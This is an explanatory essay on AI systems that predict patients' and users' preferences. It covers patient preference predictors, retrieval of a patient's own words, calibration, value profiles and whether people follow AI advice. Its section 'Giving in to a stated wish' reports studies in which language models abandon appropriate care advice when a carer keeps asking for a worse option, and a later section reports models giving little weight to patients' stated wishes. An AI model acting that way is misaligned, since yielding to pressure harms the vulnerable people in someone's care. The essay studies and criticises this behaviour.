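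Some evidence suggests that small pieces of information about a person can add up in this way. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers fitted a small neural network to 20 of one person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, without using anyone else's decisions. Networks of this kind correctly predicted 82.4% of people's other decisions, or 76.1% when people could also be undecided. No single decision shows what a person would choose in a new case, but the 20 together make it fairly predictable.

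The 20 examples were decisions about the same subject in the same format, which is far more helpful than a collection of emails. Language models given the same 20 examples improved little or not at all. The study dates from June 2025, so it did not test newer models. It suggests that someone's records can contain useful information that a language model does not use well.

A system that uses a patient's emails and purchases would usually have to learn what each clue means from data about other people. Marchegiani gives a deliberately silly example, in which a model links ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support. Even if the link were real and the prediction correct, she would say the prediction wasn't based on the patient's values, because her definition of individual evidence requires the patient to have expressed a relevant belief or commitment. Weak clues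 can therefore rebut her claim that a model without clear statements from the patient doesn't help accuracy, but not her claim that it lacks the right kind of justification.

Nobody has yet shown that ordinary digital records contain enough of these clues to predict a medical decision. Until someone does, Marchegiani's warning is a good guide for practice. When a model finds no relevant statement, its output should make that clear and present the estimate as a probability based on other people.

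### Retrieving the patient's own words

Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's records and show the relevant passages word for word. It would use vector search, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the doctor's question and returns the closest matches. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a message *m* is

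similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction matters. A search using a question about life support could then find a message about being "hooked up to machines", even though the wording is different.

The retriever would sort the passages into those for and against treatment, and show the date, source and a link to the original for each. Alice's family could see that her doubts were recent and that she had shared them only with a friend. Her family and doctors would then decide how much weight to give those doubts.

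This is a better design than a model that speaks in the patient's voice, especially when relatives are distressed and can't check where an answer came from. But it involves some of the same guesswork as a predictor. Marchegiani's sample results list a patient's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith is "a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither mentions the treatment, so the software has to assume something about what donors and religious people usually want, and some patients will be exceptions.

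A search can also miss relevant passages, as Marchegiani acknowledges, and it exposes more private information than a prediction would. A search for Alice's views on paralysis might reveal to her family an affair, her sexual orientation, or things her friends told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results before her family sees them.

The two approaches can work together. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing an old email from the patient. He had written to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, saying that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. If the system had retrieved the email, the family could read it and disagree with the model's interpretation. If a fine-tuned model had generated the citation without retrieving the email, someone would have to check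 that the email existed.

### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

Suppose 80% of people with a patient's age, sex and religion would refuse a ventilator, and this patient would have refused it too. A doctor who withholds it because of those figures gives the patient what they wanted. Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argue that this still doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, because the decision wasn't based on the patient's own reasons, and the doctor would also have withheld the ventilator from the 20% who would have wanted it.

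Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox made a related criticism of P4 before they built their own predictor. They argued that respecting someone means understanding the reasoning behind their preferences, which takes rich knowledge of the person and their life. Earp and colleagues reply that it is still useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. Relatives may also lack the understanding that Starke and Jox ask for. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates were poor at predicting how patients saw their own life stories.

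Marco Annoni's objection goes further, since it would apply even to a perfect prediction based entirely on the patient's own messages. In Annoni's view, a patient exercises autonomy through an act of self-determination, and having a preference isn't such an act. Funer and Hempeler make the same distinction when they quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient makes a decision by signing a directive, while an email that reveals the same wish is only evidence of what the patient might have decided.

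Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they think it can be respected to different degrees. On their view, a prediction that draws on the patient's own words and behaviour respects autonomy more than one based only on demographic facts, but less than an advance directive does.

Patients could also authorise a predictor in advance. If Ines signed a statement asking her doctors to consult one and listing which of her messages it could use, doctors who consulted it would be following her decision about how others should decide for her, even though she hadn't chosen the treatment. This seems the best answer to Annoni, but it only helps people who plan ahead, and they could write a directive at the same time.

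For everyone else, the objection is a good reason to give a prediction less authority than a directive, but a weaker reason to ignore the prediction. If no one knows what a patient valued, the usual fallback is to ask what a reasonable person would want. That is a judgement about people in general, so it is no more personal than a prediction for people like the patient. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests, where they don't have to stand for the patient's own choice.

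### Are hospitals using these tools?

No hospital appears to use a patient preference predictor to guide real treatment decisions. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of P4. NUS Medicine calls its version a proof of concept. It has changed the design so that the system learns from structured scenarios and shows users which of their values led to each recommendation. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) lists studies in clinical settings as future work.

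The people who would use these tools have mixed views. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea but wanted surrogates to stay in charge. Some of them feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the tools would be biased against minorities. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which German doctors were generally hesitant but thought the tools might add objectivity and save time.

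Several critics would rather put the effort into helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and that some patients have no suitable relative to speak for them. They also endorse a suggestion from two commentators, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, that a predictor could draft a directive while the person is still well, for the person to correct and approve. This could satisfy both sides. If the draft had Ines refusing a ventilator in all circumstances, for example, she could add that she would accept one for a few days after her operation.

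## How should an adviser act when it is unsure what the person wants?

Unlike an unconscious patient, Ines can answer questions and correct a wrong prediction. An adviser that is unsure of her *u*, the number she puts on life with her condition, can recommend an option based on its best guess. It can also ask her more questions, give advice that depends on her answer, show her how other patients chose, or make no recommendation.

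### Matching the advice to the uncertainty

The adviser needs to know how costly a mistake would be as well as how likely it is:

expected loss = chance the recommendation is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

For the invented patients, with the normal curve cut off at 1, recommending the better-looking option gives these results:

| What the adviser knows | Recommendation | Chance it is wrong | Expected loss |
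|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this patient | Surgery | 18% | 0.008 |
| Ines answered 0.60 once | Surgery | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Tomas answered 0.95 once | Surgery | 45% | 0.020 |
| Tomas gave four answers averaging 0.95 | Decline | 25% | 0.007 |

A loss of 0.01 is as bad as an extra 1% chance of the disability. The adviser can recommend surgery to Ines straight away, but it should ask Tomas again, because after one answer the recommendation for him still depends on which curve the adviser uses.

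Advice that is less likely to be wrong can have a larger expected loss. If an adviser tells someone to decline surgery and there is a 5% chance that this person is like Ines, who would lose 0.3 by declining, the expected loss is at least 0.015. That is nearly twice the expected loss from recommending surgery to a stranger, although the recommendation to the stranger is more likely to be wrong.

Conditional advice needs no estimate of *u*. The adviser could say, "If you would rate life with the condition above 0.9, decline." Few people think in such numbers, so it would be clearer to ask whether they would accept a one-in-ten chance of the disability to be rid of the condition. Conditional advice works well for Ines, but people near the threshold may misjudge which side they are on. If their ratings are typically off by 0.10, Tomas would wrongly place himself below 0.9 about 31% of the time,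 and Li would wrongly place himself above it about 42% of the time. Li's mistake would leave him only 0.02 worse off, so conditional advice suits him, especially if the adviser adds that both choices are reasonable.

Other patients' choices are most useful to someone who has no idea where to start. Tomas is the one patient in five who would prefer to decline surgery, and hearing that the other four chose it won't help him realize that. It might help to hear that a patient who declined had arranged his life around the condition. If nobody has surveyed earlier patients, a language model could supply a rough average. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the digital twins estimated the average answer about as accurately as a sample of ten people would. An adviser should label such an average as simulated.

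If the adviser makes no recommendation, Ines keeps her condition until someone acts, which leaves her 0.3 worse off than surgery would. Holding back makes sense when waiting does little harm and something is about to change, for example if she received her diagnosis this morning or expects a test result on Friday. Even then, the adviser should tell her the odds.

### What people want and what assistants do

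People seem to want an assistant to change its approach when it is unsure. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 conversations in five languages. The assistant had earlier learned a preference that had since stayed the same, become doubtful or changed. The judges picked the reply they liked best.

| Assistant's reply | Preference established | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
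|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Updates to a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When a user's preference was uncertain, people split almost evenly between three cautious replies, so an assistant doesn't always have to ask a question. By contrast, eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, mainly acted on the earlier preference in 59% of uncertain cases and in 52% of cases where the user had revised that preference.

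In uncertain cases, the models picked a suitable reply from four candidates 82% of the time, but wrote one themselves only 37% of the time. When Dey and colleagues told them which approach to take, the models did so 95% of the time. A developer could therefore use separate software to calculate the expected loss and instruct the model whether to recommend or ask.

Language models wrote the study's test conversations, including one about whether a user still preferred savoury food. People may want an adviser to ask more questions about surgery than about a snack. The study did not test the newest models.

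### Is the stated confidence justified?

These policies only work if the adviser's confidence is accurate. An adviser is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. Researchers usually sort predictions into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

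Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested a model's confidence in its predictions about 783 users of a Luxembourgish news site. The model was given between 3 and 72 of a user's earlier likes and dislikes of other people's comments, then predicted the user's next reaction. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its answer.

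| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's past reactions that were likes | 59.0% | 66% | 63% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 75% | 72% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned on other users | 75.8% | 78% | 66% | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was almost as confident when wrong as when right. It was also more accurate than a smaller version but worse calibrated, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time, but the researchers could not check its calibration in this way because they could not get its probabilities through Google's standard interface.

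An adviser also needs to predict better than a pooled model. About 61% of all the reactions were likes, so always predicting a like would have been more accurate than both the untuned model and predictions from the user's own history. Stating 61% confidence every time would also be well calibrated, even though it uses no information about the individual.

The best test of the adviser's calibration for Ines would use answers of hers that it hasn't seen, but she is unlikely to give enough of them. If a perfectly calibrated adviser made 20 predictions about her with 80% confidence, it could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right. Researchers therefore combine many people's results, which can hide poor performance for unusual people. Suppose an adviser always states 80% confidence and is right for 90% of typical patients but only 40% of unusual ones. If one patient in five is unusual, the adviser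 is right 80% of the time overall and looks well calibrated.

Splitting the results by how unusual people are would reveal the problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models read people's Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models were more accurate for people with middling scores. For people with very high or low scores, they often stayed near the middle of the scale, or were accurate at one end but not the other. Giving a model the posts did not consistently make its answers more accurate. These models are old, but the same test would suit newer ones.

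### The values a model brings

If Ines doesn't say what she wants, a language model will still weigh the risks somehow. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases with no stated preferences and had each rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 3.0, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. The advice a patient gets without stating preferences could therefore depend on which company's assistant they use.

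Basu then added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length. All four models acknowledged these values every time, but their ratings moved by only 13–27% of the largest possible shift. Small shifts may be appropriate, because some preferences should make little difference to how chest discomfort is treated. The direction of the shifts is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the expected direction in only 62.5% of the relevant tests, while DeepSeek-R1's did so in all of them. This is only a pilot study, with two cases and ratings from the models themselves.

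Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Physicians checked labels showing whether each option promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and fairness. The researchers estimated a weight for each value from

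log-odds of choosing option A = Σ weight × (A's label − B's label)

The 25 physicians who answered often disagreed. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Each of the twelve models answered every case ten times. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times. The models' responses usually covered values on both sides before giving a recommendation.

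Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians'. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave respect for the patient's wishes 6–13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The cases stated what the patient or surrogate wanted, so these four models had this information and still gave it less weight. The percentages are rough, because only two models kept the same ranking of the four values when other physicians relabelled the cases.

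A single doctor might also give the same answer ten times. But a patient can ask another doctor, while a popular assistant could give the same slant to millions of people. Neither study tested the newest models.

### Advice fitted to a value profile

One remedy is to tell the model what the user values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built profiles from a 57-question survey covering 19 values, such as security, achievement and caring for others. They chose 152 varied profiles from 959 Americans and tested them on held-out scenarios from a set of 1,501, each involving a conflict between two values.

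For each scenario, their software calculates

score = importance to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is measured against the user's own average, so it can be negative. Suppose Ines's importance scores are 1.2 for independence, 0.8 for security and −0.6 for achievement, and their relevance to her question is 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying importance by relevance gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so the software prompts the model to emphasise independence and security and to play down achievement.

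A GPT-4o-mini judge then rated which values the advice expressed, and GPT-4o rated the advice's logic from 1 to 5. The match below is the rank correlation between the value ratings and the user's profile.

| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Match with user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
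| The most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The most relevant values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, and this was also true for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models are well behind the current best. Human readers' ratings of how strongly the advice expressed the selected values rose only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6, and they did not rate the fine-tuned version for this.

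The match was worst for people who put power, status or achievement first, perhaps because developers train models to be caring and cautious. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice matched to someone's values may be more persuasive, which would help anyone trying to manipulate that person. A good match also doesn't mean a good recommendation, since an assistant could talk about how much Tomas values stability and still advise him to have the operation.

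### Sharing a person's reasons or their decision

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment that separated an adviser's reasons from its recommendation. The researchers showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. Each person compared three AI advisers and chose which one they would ask about a similar decision.

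| Adviser | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Shares the person's reasons but recommends the opposite decision | 40% |
| Shares both reasons and decision | 31% |
| Shares the decision but gives other reasons | 29% |

People may like to hear the best case for the other side in terms they care about. For Ines, that could mean explaining how declining surgery might protect her independence. But the researchers inferred each person's "decision" from a values questionnaire instead of asking what they would choose. Some people may have picked the opposing adviser because the questionnaire predicted their decision wrongly.

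The preference for shared reasons weakened when people chose advisers for new tasks. People also became warier as the adviser gained more control. They rejected every adviser in 12% of choices for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

People often follow an AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to a 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

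People who received personal advice had slightly lower wellbeing just after the conversation than the control group, who talked about hobbies, and the groups did not differ at the follow-up. One conversation may be too little to change someone's life, and the participants were not patients deciding about surgery. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Because a filter removed potentially harmful messages, the trial doesn't show that unfiltered advice is safe.

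Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved their wellbeing at follow-up compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with conversations about hobbies.

In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The model received either no personal information, summaries of earlier conversations, or a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a survey. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the control group. The model in the conversation-summary group had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off more than anything it knew about them. The difference narrowed over the week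 for the survey group.

### Giving in to a stated wish

Giving users what they ask for can also harm them. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 450 cases in which a simulated carer asked for advice about an older person, a child or an animal. Some carers only asked follow-up questions, while others kept requesting a clearly worse option. The table shows how often models that started with appropriate advice gave inappropriate advice within five turns.

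| Model | Ordinary follow-up | Carer wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

These figures come from an AI judge, which may exaggerate the effect. In a smaller set of conversations, requests for the worse option raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points according to the AI judge's ratings, but by 20 and 17 points according to those of two medical trainees.

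In cases about older people, the models gave in about equally often whether the patient or their adult child made the request. When the child asked for the worse option, the models rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted. They tried in 12.6% of the replies where they first went wrong, and in 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where they never went wrong.

These results fit with Basu's finding that models changed their recommendations only slightly when told a patient's values. A general value may change a recommendation less than a repeated request for a particular treatment. An adviser should usually give the value more weight than the request, use it to compare treatments, and ask why the person wants that particular one. The adviser should correct Ines if she refuses surgery because she has the odds wrong, but agreeing with Tomas is not sycophantic if he understands the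 odds and still declines.

### When advice creates its own evidence

Suppose 60 of 100 patients would choose surgery unaided and 40 would decline. An adviser predicts that all 100 want surgery and recommends it, and 12 of the 40 go along. Because 72 patients then choose surgery, the prediction seems to be 72% accurate instead of 60%. If developers train the next version on these choices, it may recommend surgery more firmly. Suppose it advises another 100 patients with the same preferences, and 20 of the 40 who would have declined go along. Its apparent accuracy rises to 80%, although these patients want the same things as the first group.

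In that example the advice changed what people did. Advice could also change what people want, which is harder to detect. Akbulut and colleagues cite research on how recommender systems can shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them. This may have happened in their own trial, where people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice after five days of AI advice. An assistant that concluded they naturally prefer AI might be mistaking its own influence for their preference. Every participant used AI, though, so the trial can't show that AI caused the change. Neither this trial nor the British one tested whether advice changed what people wanted from the decisions they discussed.

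An adviser can reduce the problem by recording Ines's answers before it recommends anything and testing its predictions only against those answers. It should also record its recommendations, so that nobody later mistakes her compliance for an independent choice. Where the options are nearly equal, as they are for Li, developers could give some randomly chosen people the facts without a recommendation. In the example above, 60% of that group would choose surgery, which would show that the advice had raised the share choosing surgery by 12 percentage points. Later satisfaction is a weaker check, since people may come to like whatever they were steered towards.

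### When a weak prediction is still worth using

Generic advice is also a prediction. It assumes that this person wants what most people want, and it brings in the model's own default values. The problems above therefore don't automatically favour generic advice, and it is better to compare the personal prediction with the generic one.

The table shows how much utility per patient each kind of information would add to generic advice for the invented patients. The estimates assume that *u* is as predictable as the survey answers in Twin-2K-500. They overstate the gains because they use the full normal curve.

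| Information about the patient | Surgery succeeds 90% of the time | Surgery succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini twin | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Ridge regression | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| One direct answer | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| *u* exactly | 0.023 | 0.060 |

At 90%, surgery suits most patients, and the twin's predictions almost never change the recommendation. At 80%, half the patients should have surgery and half should decline, so even weak evidence is useful. In that case, the gain is proportional to the square root of the share of differences between patients that the predictions explain. The twin explains only 9% of these differences but achieves 30% of the possible gain, because √0.09 = 0.3. Predictions are therefore most useful where people disagree most, provided that they are calibrated and beat a pooled model.

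Some evidence of this comes from outside medicine. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) considers a platform that chooses between ten language models. If the platform knew a user's tastes, assigning that user one model for every question would work about as well as picking from ten finished answers to each question without using those tastes. The platform would first have to learn the user's tastes, though, and tastes in answers are easier to learn than preferences about surgery.

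One direct answer beats both predictions in the table, so an adviser should ask about anything serious. But people don't want to answer questions about every small choice, and an adviser can't ask them about options they have never heard of. An adviser could use a prediction to decide which treatments to mention to Ines first and which question to ask her, then base its recommendation on her answer.
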